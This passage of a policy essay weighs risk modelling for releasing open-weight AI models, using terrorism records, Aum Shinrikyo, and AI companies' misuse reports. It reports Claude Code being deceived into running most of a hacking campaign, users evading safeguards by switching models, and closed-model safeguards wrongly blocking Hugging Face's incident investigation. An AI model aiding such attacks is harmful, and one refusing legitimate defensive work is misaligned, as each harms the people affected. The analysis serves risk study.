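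Falling prices also matter, because an attacker who can afford more attempts needs less skill in each. AISI estimated that one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one run with Claude cost as much as about 71 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model was less capable, which offsets some of this advantage. Kimi K3 completed the whole network in one attempt out of ten. If that rate held and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give an attacker about a 65% chance of at least one success, though failed attempts against a real company might alert someone.

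Some dangerous uses also depend on how defenders behave. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. A tester trying to predict this harm before the model was released would have needed to know how quickly browser makers deliver fixes, as well as how good the model was at writing attacks.

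Developers can allow for some of this by requiring a wide margin below the threshold, but have little evidence about how wide it should be. OpenAI used o3 as its reference point in August 2025. By late January 2026 the open model Kimi K2.5 had scored slightly higher than o3 on Epoch AI's general index, although the difference was within the margin of error and the index does not measure biological skill. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace. Institutes can keep testing a published model as tools improve, which would give defenders some warning and help the developer decide about its next model.

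## Records of misuse and risk models that include intent

The Massachusetts trial could not measure how many people would try to cause serious harm, so analysts have to estimate this from records of real plots and attacks. These records cover several hundred people who sought chemical or biological weapons, most of whom apparently had little skill. Because the records leave out skilled people who never tried, analysts cannot calculate an attempt rate from them.

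### Chemical and biological plots since 1990

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps a public database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots by violent non-state groups and individuals. In *Foundational Datasets*, Binder (2025) counts 593 events from 1990 to mid-2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and most of the rest were plots that the plotters abandoned or the authorities stopped. Attackers used a chemical agent in 83.5% of the 284 cases and a biological agent in 9.9% (28 cases). Since 2011, every biological attack in the database has involved a toxin, which is a poison made by a living thing and cannot spread from person to person.

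Binder's "success" rate for each ideology, such as 61% for cults, is the share of events that got as far as an attack, whether or not anyone was hurt. By a stricter test, 65 attacks are known to have killed someone with the agent. That is 23% of the 284, although the report gives 31.3%, which would be 89 attacks. About 56% of the 284 appear to have injured someone. There were 546 known deaths over the whole period.

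A lack of skill explains many of the failures. Binder concludes that attackers generally have no significant chemical or biological experience, and that the few sophisticated attempts with biological agents were crimes involving insiders. START also lists 541 individuals, going back to 1932, of whom 245 pursued biological agents. It has education data for only 148 of the 541, and 54 of those had some postgraduate education. The share among all 541 is probably lower, since newspapers are more likely to mention a suspect's doctorate than the lack of one.

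People did not need much training to kill on a smaller scale. Twelve attackers on the list each killed at least five people, 203 in total. Only one of the twelve is known to have had an advanced education, and all had criminal rather than ideological motives. Ranked by scientific training, most of them would probably have been near the bottom.

The abandoned plots show that the attempt rate depends partly on how difficult a weapon is to make. START knows of 32 such plots, and in at least 12 cases the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. In 2017 an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plot, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, and then returned to chemicals before the authorities stopped it.

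START does not count the people able to attack. If a million people could grow a dangerous pathogen, which is a round guess, the 28 biological attacks in about 35 years would come to less than one attempt a year among them. The true rate among capable people may be lower, because many of the 28 attackers probably could not have grown a pathogen. But START relies on public sources, so it misses plots that governments kept secret. Chinese authorities, for example, reported only 24 events in the whole period, 22 of them by a single group in 1998.

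### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the apocalypse, had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its biological weapons apparently harmed nobody. The fullest study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), draws on the accounts of insiders, some of them on death row. The details below come from a summary in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research.

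In 1990 the cult ran for parliament and won almost no votes. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, then ordered his followers to obtain botulinum toxin, because one of them had told him it was the most potent poison. They collected soil that might contain the bacterium and grew the contents in large homemade tanks. The researchers estimate that the cult produced 450 metric tons of yellow liquid. The liquid had no effect on mice, and a member who fell into a tank and nearly drowned showed no sign of illness. The cult still sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Imperial Palace.

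In 1993 cult members attempted an anthrax attack using a vaccine strain. They sprayed it as a liquid from the roof of a building in a residential area, and neighbours complained about the smell. Police took samples but did not test them until after the cult attacked the Tokyo underground two years later.

The head of the biological programme had done doctoral work in virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. Bleek thinks both failures most likely happened because the cult never obtained a dangerous strain. Members had avoided ordering from culture collections because they feared investigators could trace the purchase, so the risk of being caught had already limited what they could do. Even with a dangerous strain, they would still have had to grow it, avoid infecting themselves and spread it. Their homemade nozzle spouted liquid instead of producing a fine spray.

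Help with one step might not have saved the programme. Suppose the cult had a 10% chance of getting past each of these four obstacles (the figures are invented), and so a one in 10,000 chance of getting past them all. An adviser who removed one obstacle entirely would have raised that to one in 1,000. An adviser who raised the chance at every step to 50% would have raised it to one in 16. A test of how well a model helps with a single step may therefore be a poor guide to the danger of a model that helps a little with every step.

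The cult had more success with chemistry. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Jean Pascal Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Danzig, quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), says this is because a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

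An analyst who had correctly judged in 1993 that Aum's biological weapons did not work might have dismissed the cult as harmless. But its repeated attempts were evidence of an intent that outlasted each failure. Bleek also concludes that failed attacks may be followed by successful ones, but warns against generalizing from such an odd group, several of whose members had visited an archive in Serbia to learn about earthquake machines. There are also few cases to compare it with, as Bleek knows of only one other non-state effort to make and spread anthrax or an aerosolized biological weapon, the letters posted to American politicians and journalists in 2001.

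### What AI companies see of their users

AI companies have a newer source of evidence, because they can read what people ask their hosted models to do. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish reports on misuse, and Anthropic's are unusually detailed about individual cases.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it named GTG-1002, using its programming agent Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work with mostly standard, freely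 available tools. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE, which keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, says the group had a "likely China nexus". The aim was to collect intelligence. The operators deceived Claude for a while by claiming that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them, and a company can observe such activity only if it hosts the model.

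Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Users wanted to steal secrets, extort money, run dating scams, track dissidents, spread propaganda and build conventional weapons. A cell in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and came back within hours of an apparently failed test to find out what had gone wrong.

The report's five biology cases are harder to interpret. They involve working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, whose research could lead to treatments or to weapons. Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm, and says that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such highly technical work. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

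None of the five cases involved an amateur trying to make a weapon, the kind of person companies had in mind when they wrote their lower thresholds. This is only weak evidence that such people are rare, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable. The company also says that users who openly state malicious aims are often unsophisticated, since skilled users know how to make a request look innocent. An analyst who multiplied skill by visible intent, as in Singer's formula, could therefore give the most dangerous people low scores.

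Anthropic's analysts avoid multiplication for a related reason. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scores 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Each score adds up points for the user's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The paper gives the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working computer worm while experimenting. Multiplying by an intent of zero would give a risk of zero, although the worm would work just as well for someone who stole it. Guru, Moix and Klein say their scores show which cases deserve attention and do not predict attacks.

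Among people already misusing Claude, technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so it was a poor guide to how much the model contributed and how much damage might follow. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and the total number of people who tried is unknown, so the 832 accounts cannot be used to calculate an attempt rate either.

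These reports also miss whatever happens outside the company's service. Anthropic found that a Chinese developer of military targeting software was running a second model on an internal network. The Yemeni cell had built simulation tools that worked offline. A platform serving virologists sent the requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model, and its operator returned within days of being banned. If these users had relied only on open weights running on their own computers, no company could have read their prompts or closed their accounts. A lack of reported misuse is therefore very weak evidence that an open model is safe.

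### Four numbers multiplied together

Some researchers combine such evidence into an estimate of total harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine kinds of cyber attack and breaks the risk of each into four factors:

expected harm = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The researchers first used intelligence on past attacks, historical cases and expert review to estimate these factors for a world where attackers use little or no AI. They then chose indicators of how much a model would help an attacker, and worked out how a change in the indicators should change each factor.

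An example with invented numbers for a year of criminal extortion shows how the calculation works:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 20% |
| Attacks per group | 4 | 6 | 50% |
| Chance of success | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 10% |
| Expected harm | $20 million | $47.5 million | 138% |

Four fairly modest increases more than double the harm. An analyst who considered only how well each attack works, and kept the number of attacks at 200, would estimate the harm at $26.4 million, an increase of 32%. That analyst would miss most of the added harm, even though planning against capabilities is supposed to be the cautious choice.

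The researchers used expert estimates for numbers that the records could not provide. Nine cybersecurity specialists took part in a Delphi study of one scenario, in which they gave estimates separately, saw a summary of the group's answers, and revised their own. The researchers also experimented with language models to produce estimates on a larger scale, and one specialist checked the results for implausible values.

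Such estimates deserve some suspicion, since experts and forecasters had greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the Massachusetts trial. Exchanging answers helps experts correct individual mistakes but not one they all share, and a single reviewer can catch only what looks wrong to them.

Analysts can at least calculate how much the uncertainty affects the estimate. Suppose each of the four figures without AI could be off by a factor of two in either direction. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the true harm could be as low as $1.25 million or as high as $320 million. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the likely range would be roughly $5 million to $80 million. Experts who share assumptions probably make related errors, so the realistic range lies between these two.

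In a sensitivity test, the analyst varies one input at a time to see which matters most. When the estimate is a simple product, doubling any factor doubles the result, so the factor with the widest plausible range matters most. Analysts can study many past extortion attacks, but for biological weapons, the number of capable people who will try might be uncertain by a factor of 100, so even a perfect laboratory trial would hardly narrow the estimate of total harm.

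### Attackers who adapt

American officials had used a similar formula for terrorism, multiplying threat (the chance of an attack) by vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and by consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that such methods can fail to direct money where it would reduce risk most. The main difficulty is that terrorists choose their targets after looking at the defences, so an analyst cannot estimate threat separately as a fixed number.

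Suppose attackers strike a large port ten times a year and a small one twice. They have a 50% chance of success at the large port and 40% at the small one, and each success causes a loss of 100. The government can afford either to cut the success rate at the large port to 10%, or to cut it to 25% at both. If the number of attacks at each port stays the same, the expected yearly loss is 180 with all the money spent on the large port and 300 with the money divided, so the government should spend it all on the large port. But if the attackers then move all twelve attacks to the small port, the expected loss rises to 480, whereas with the money divided it would still be 300.

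Users of AI models adapt in the same way. The platform that served virologists got around Anthropic's safeguards by switching to another company's model. Another researcher, who was planning experiments on bird flu, used older and weaker Claude models because safeguards blocked the work on stronger ones. Anthropic judged that those models gave only limited help, so the safeguard was still useful after the researcher adapted. It would have been less useful if a strong open model had been available for the same work.

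Binder mentions that a government might do better not to strengthen some obstacles to chemical plots, because a plotter who gives up on chemicals may adapt by building a bomb, which is more likely to work.

Cox, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, recommends a two-level model instead. The analyst predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that does best against the response it would provoke. In the ports example, this means dividing the money. The four-factor cyber model could also allow for adaptation, but only if someone re-estimated the factors for each defence.

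Past records are also a poor guide to rare events. *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* uses Norway, where one man killed 77 people in July 2011, as an example of a country whose past gives a poor basis for predicting next year's deaths from terrorism. Combining many countries gives a steadier average, but at least 43% of the attacks in START's database took place amid insurgencies, in countries such as Iraq and Afghanistan, and are of little use for estimating Norway's risk. A count of zero is also hard to interpret. The database contains no biological attacks with anything other than a toxin between 2012 and mid-2024, but if such attacks happen at a constant average rate, that is compatible with a true rate as high as about one every four years.

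Some of these calculations are still useful despite these objections. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cited Cox in a review of the Department of Homeland Security and concluded that the pitfalls of risk analysis are sometimes minor and sometimes invalidate the results. The department needed staff who could tell which pitfalls were serious. Even an estimate with a wide range can justify a cheap precaution.

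Models of attackers' choices have their own weakness, because an analyst cannot work out an attacker's best response without knowing what the attacker wants. A spy's best response may be to stay hidden, while an extortionist's may be to move on to a richer victim. The analyst also has to assume that attackers choose sensibly, but Aum Shinrikyo sprayed Tokyo with a liquid that had failed to harm mice in the cult's own tests.

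## Whether the doctrine carries over to AI release

A developer about to publish a model's weights cannot learn from records of past plots how many of the people who download them will want to do harm. Planning against capabilities rather than intentions seems to avoid this problem, because it does not require that number. The case for planning this way is stronger here than in most of the military examples, but it supports testing what a model can do much more than it supports ranking attackers by strength.

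### The case for leaving intent out

The best recent case is in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. The paper sorts possible users into four groups by skill and resources, from ordinary people with ready-made tools to organizations with as much money and computing power as the developer. Publishing the weights gives the model to all four groups at once, and the stronger groups can pass altered versions to the weaker ones. Tse and colleagues therefore think an open model may need to count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

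The argument has four premises. The developer cannot screen users, it cannot take the weights back if users' intentions change, it can test the model before release, and some of the very many users will be hostile.

The premise about screening is sound. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely through a hosted service, and finally as published weights. The partners had time to look for problems, but Z.AI learned nothing from vetting them about the people who later downloaded the weights.

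Few people dispute that publication is permanent. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* concedes that open models may be impossible to withdraw if someone discovers a dangerous capability after release. Meanwhile, the attempt rate can change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more wars outside the great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. Its reasons include a higher success rate and, with less confidence, more attempts.

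The premise about testing is the weakest of the four. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes make weapons of mass destruction. If developers cannot show that a strong model is below a threshold, a strict capability rule will block the release of nearly every strong model, while a lenient one will block only those that have failed a test.

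The security dilemma, a serious objection to the maxim, hardly applies here, because a company that keeps its weights private threatens nobody.

### When numbers make up for rare intent

The remaining premise, that some users will be hostile, is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a release makes *N* people newly able to attempt an attack, and each has a chance *q* of trying in a given year. One person refrains with probability 1 − *q*. If they decide independently, all of them refrain with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*, so:

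chance of at least one attempt = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

| People newly able | *q* = 1 in 10 million | *q* = 1 in a million | *q* = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 million | 10% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 10 million | 63% | Over 99.99% | Practically 100% |

Planners can ignore intent only when the expected number of attempts, *N* times *q*, is well above one. Here *N* is the number of newly capable people and *q* is the chance that any one of them makes an attempt. Suppose an analyst puts *q* at one in a million and the true figure is ten times higher. With ten million newly capable people, at least one attempt is almost certain under either figure. With 100,000, the chance of at least one attempt is 63% rather than the 10% the analyst would have calculated.

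Even when a developer can ignore intent in judging whether anyone will try, intent still affects the chance that someone succeeds. Suppose ten million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and 2% of attempts succeed. The chance of at least one success that year is 18%. If each person is ten times less likely to try, the chance falls to 2%. A developer that cares about harm, and not just attempts, therefore still needs to know roughly how many people will try.

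Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a calculation of this kind with real estimates. He considered only individuals and very small groups who might engineer a virus to start an epidemic, not states. He assumed that future AI systems would teach laboratory skills well enough for another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help plan an attack. He estimated that, without further precautions, the number of people able to engineer such a virus would rise from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%.

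Righetti assumes that about one attack in five would grow into an epidemic. A 1% annual chance of an epidemic therefore implies about 0.05 attacks a year, or one every twenty years. Because that rate is far below one a year, doubling the attempt rate would almost double the risk. The estimate therefore still depends on intent, even with nearly a million capable people.

The estimate is very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15% to 13%, and the eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed his work gave a median of 0.6%. He also assumes that the attempt rate among capable science graduates would double with the technology, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. An analyst who holds the attempt rate *q* fixed while *N* grows may therefore underestimate the danger.

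The formula also treats people as independent, although one notorious attack may inspire others. Suppose *q* is one in 100,000 in one year out of ten and zero in the other nine. A population of 100,000 would make the same number of attempts on average as in the table's middle column, but the chance of an attempt in a randomly chosen year would fall from 10% to about 6%, because the attempts would all happen in the bad years. Quiet years should give little reassurance to a developer that publishes weights permanently, since the weights will still be available in the bad years.

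An openly released model cannot be recalled, which strengthens the case for ignoring intent, because a 10% yearly chance that someone attempts to misuse it grows to about 65% over ten years. But if another developer would publish an equally capable model six months later, the release adds risk only during those six months, when the chance of an attempt is about 5%. The added risk therefore depends on the lag between open models as well as the attempt rate.

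### Why ranking attackers by strength misleads

*N* matters because few people have both the skill and the motive for an attack. *Dark Speculation* (2025) attributes to the writer Holden Karnofsky the idea that the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want one hardly overlap, and that AI could teach the second group what the first group knows. David Manheim, a risk researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, similarly says that such attacks are rare because most people "don't want to do terrorism" and those who do seldom have the expertise. On this account, the people to worry about are those with the motive but not the skill, whom a ranking by strength puts at the bottom.

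CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* pictures each attacker as climbing a ladder on which some rungs are already in place. A model supplies some of the missing rungs. A strong attacker has few missing, so a model cannot add much. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Novices | States |
|---|---|---|
| Number able to attempt an attack | 1 million | 10 |
| Yearly attempt rate | 1 in a million | 1% |
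| Chance of success without the model | 0.5% | 89% |
| Chance of success with the model | 2% | 90% |
| Successes a year without the model | 0.005 | 0.089 |
| Successes a year with the model | 0.020 | 0.090 |
| Successes the model adds | 0.015 | 0.001 |

The states are the greater threat with or without the model, so a defence ministry would be right to worry more about them. But the developer has to decide whether to publish, and publishing adds fifteen times as many successes among the novices as among the states.

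The model adds more expected harm through states than through novices if a state's successful attack does more than fifteen times as much harm as a novice's. For example, if a novice's successful attack kills 1,000 people and a state's kills 100,000, the model adds 15 expected deaths a year from novice attacks and 100 from state attacks. A model can also make successful attacks worse. If a state's successful attack would kill 10,000 people without the model and 12,000 with it, expected deaths from state attacks rise from 890 to 1,080 a year, although the states' success rate barely changes. A developer that measured only success rates would miss nearly all of this increase, which is a good reason to test separately for help with novel weapons.

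The weakest attackers do not always gain the most either. Zhang argues that real experts need only marginal help, but *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* found no consistent pattern across its nine cyber scenarios in whether AI helped weak or strong attackers more. Some states also have a good deal to gain. A reader of the online essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* commented that North Korea probably could not build a leading model but might well be able to adapt a published one.

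Righetti's figures suggest that roughly 70% of the additional attempts due to AI help would come from science graduates, the middle group in expertise. He divides the population into about 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates, 20 million science graduates and 200 million other people. With AI help, the share able to make a virus rises from 20% to 40% among the biologists, from 1% to 11% among the graduates, and from 0.1% to 1% among the rest. The 70% comes from multiplying each group's size, ability and attempt rate. The biologists are too few to add much, and most people in the third group still could not do the work.

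Capability-only profiles are still useful for designing tests. Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organization, equipment, money and time. One example is a radicalized graduate researcher who works alone, can use a university laboratory and has less than $1,000 to spend. Zhang suggests that a test for this attacker should use participants with expertise and measure how much the AI helps them with planning, since the researcher already knows the science. Testers can use the profile to decide whom to recruit, but not to estimate how many such researchers exist or how many would attack.

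None of the six attributes is intent, but Zhang defines time as how long an attacker pursues a harmful aim. Someone who persists for six months instead of a week may simply be more motivated. Kehm objected to this practice of counting motive as part of capability.

### Where the military comparison fits and fails

| | Military planner | Developer publishing weights | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions | Hidden and changeable | Unknown and changeable | Good |
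| Time | Forces take years to build | Nobody can recall the weights | Good |
| Provocation | Arming may alarm the adversary | Withholding alarms nobody | Better than in the original |
| Evidence of capability | Easier for existing forces than for future ones | Easier for today's tools than for tomorrow's | Fair |
| Adversary | Usually one named state | Millions of people, nearly all harmless | Poor |
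| Source of the capability | The adversary builds it | The developer supplies part of it | Poor |
| Deterrence | Preparing may deter an attack | Withholding deters nobody, and the strongest attackers are often states that already fear retaliation | Poor |
| Cost of caution | Mostly money | Research, defence and competition | Poor |

The most important mismatch between the doctrine and AI release is that a developer helps create the capability it is worried about. The cruisers in the naval textbook existed whether or not the commander planned for them. A developer is more like an arms exporter, who needs to know who the buyer is and what the sale would add to the buyer's weapons, and can't learn either from the buyer's existing strength.

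A defender of the maxim can reply that caution is more justified for the developer than for the commander, because the developer can stop the harm at its source, while the commander could only prepare for it. Similarly, an arms exporter who cannot find out who the buyers are has to decide whether to sell based on what the weapon can do. This is a good reply, but it supports a rule about the model's capability rather than the attackers'.

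Deterrence may also work on states but not on lone attackers, who may not fear retaliation, as the Defense Science Board noted about hackers. Anthropic's policy of April 2026, as Zhang quotes it, accounts for this difference for novel weapons by referring to the strongest plausible attackers that are "not bound by a credible governance regime". Deciding who is bound requires judging how a government is likely to behave, and such judgements have been wrong before. Secret weapons programmes also make it hard to know whether a government is bound.

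Withholding the weights may do little to protect against the strongest states. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that he most fears an authoritarian government with AI more powerful than America's. He thought it irrelevant whether that government published the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret for its army and security services.

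The losses from withholding model weights are harder to compare with the "over insurance" of the Cold War. In July 2026 more than 70 companies signed an open letter, published by Microsoft (2026), arguing that open weights strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. The bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90% by moving engineers to Chinese open models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* considers the damage that restrictions would do to innovation and liberty a greater risk than open models themselves.

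Defenders may need open models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. The company used open models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer that withholds weights to hinder attackers may also hinder such investigators, though a hosted service that recognized the investigators could have avoided this problem.

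Amodei accepts the letter's points about competition and customer control but doubts that wide access generally helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years. If he is right, the drawbacks of withholding a model matter less in biology than in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses.

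*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and estimates that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. It argues that publishing them would probably still do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to study how to keep later AI systems under control, and because the public would learn what AI can do. Its author would not campaign for publication, but advises people who worry mainly about losing control of AI not to campaign against it either.

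This conclusion depends on a belief about a different risk. The author expects AI to kill about 20% of humanity, or around 1.6 billion people. A year of publication would then be worth 100,000 deaths if it lowered that expected toll by more than one part in 16,000. Someone who thought the larger risk was a thousand times smaller would need a reduction of about 6%, which is much harder to believe. The benefit is also doubtful. A reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest DeepSeek models and preferred small ones, which developers could publish with less danger.

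Righetti's figures imply about 12,000 additional deaths a year, roughly an eighth of the essay's estimate, although the two estimates cover somewhat different capabilities. The essay assumes that the yearly chance of a pandemic rises by a little over 0.1 percentage points, compared with Righetti's 0.85, but it models a disease that kills 30 million people, compared with his median of 2.5 million. According to the essay, its estimate depends heavily on the number of at least slightly competent bioterrorists. A better count of capable and willing people would therefore improve both estimates.

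### Three decisions and three rules

A company may have to decide whether to publish a model, who can use a hosted version, and how well to guard the weights against theft. It could base these decisions on capability alone, combine scores for capability and intent in a matrix, or apply a capability gate, weighing attempt rates only if the model gives dangerous help.

| Decision | Capability only | Capability–intent matrix | Gate, then weighing |
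|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Stops every model above the threshold, whatever the cost | Tends to overlook large groups with very low attempt rates | Weighs harm against cost only for models above the gate |
| Hosted access | Shuts out security professionals along with attackers | Uses what the company learns about each applicant | Vets applicants only for dangerous functions |
| Protection from theft | Prepares for the strongest states even if they show no interest | Matches protection to likely thieves | Sets a minimum, then adds protection where there are signs of targeting |

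Ranking attackers by strength works best against theft, because a thief's capability exists independently of the company, as an enemy's fleet does, and a stronger thief is more likely to succeed. But the people most likely to steal a model may not be the ones it would help most. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework, in a passage Zhang quotes, that the groups likely to gain the most help with weapons of mass destruction have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at RAND's level OC3.

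The matrix suits hosted access, where the company can vet applicants and watch what they do, but not open publication, because analysts designed it to score one attacker at a time. On a scale from 0 to 10, an attempt rate of one in a million would round to zero, and multiplying by zero would remove the group from the ranking. Yet if ten million people each have that rate, at least one attempt is almost certain. A matrix for open weights would need to include each group's size and use actual rates instead of scores, making it a calculation like Righetti's.

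For open publication, the practical choice is between a rule based on capability alone and the gate followed by weighing. The capability rule is easier to apply. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that capability thresholds are the most common kind in developers' safety frameworks, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards that set clear thresholds for open release. But a capability rule could soon block most strong open models, at least because of hacking, since the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

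Several recent proposals come close to using capability as a gate and then weighing other factors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, because risk also depends on how many malicious actors there are and how willing they are to use the model. It recommends that capability thresholds trigger precautions, and that risk estimates inform the final decision but not determine it until they are more reliable. Amodei wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* combines model testing with staged release and support for defenders. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours openness where society can monitor misuse and respond to it.

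Tse and colleagues also belong here, despite their strict view of capability. They would suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line, such as one for biological or cyber attacks, and freely publish any model whose risk stays broadly acceptable even after tampering. For models in between, they recommend staged or restricted release. They also want developers to consider how well society could withstand an attack, which brings their rule close to what Smith called net capability. But societies differ, and published weights reach all of them. A model might be safe enough for a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA but not for one that doesn't.

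It makes sense to ask about capability first. If a model gives attackers no additional help, it adds no harm, however many attacks they attempt. But a low attempt rate today is a poor reason to ignore a large uplift, because the rate may rise after the developer has lost control of the weights.

An invented case shows how the weighing could work above the gate. Suppose a release would make a million people newly able to attack, 2% of their attempts would succeed, and each success would cost $1 trillion. Withholding the model would prevent all of this. The break-even attempt rate is the yearly cost of withholding divided by the product of those three numbers. Suppose also that experts estimate that the true rate is between one in 100 million and one in a million.

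- If withholding costs $100 million a year, the break-even rate is one in 200 million. Every expert's estimate is higher, so the developer should withhold the model.
- If withholding costs $2 billion, the break-even rate is one in 10 million. The estimates fall on both sides, and the decision depends on which expert is right.
- If withholding costs $100 billion, the break-even rate is one in 200,000. Every estimate is lower, so the developer should publish.

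If a rival would soon publish an equally capable model, withholding would prevent less harm and the break-even rate would rise. The estimates must also be ranges, because a single best guess would not show whether plausible values fall on both sides of that rate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to produce such ranges. Analysts ask experts for a probability distribution for each factor, draw many random values from those distributions, and report the resulting spread of total risk.

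The main danger of this rule is that a company that wants to publish can pick a low attempt rate, much as Bernis's commanders believed whatever suited their plans. Judging by capability alone leaves less room for this, although a company can also choose easy tests. Outside review would help with both problems. Righetti asked his reviewers for their own estimates as well as comments on his. The essay on open weights is sympathetic to publication, but says it would be "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to publish a model that might well help amateurs make biological weapons, unless an impartial and legitimate third party had made the decision.
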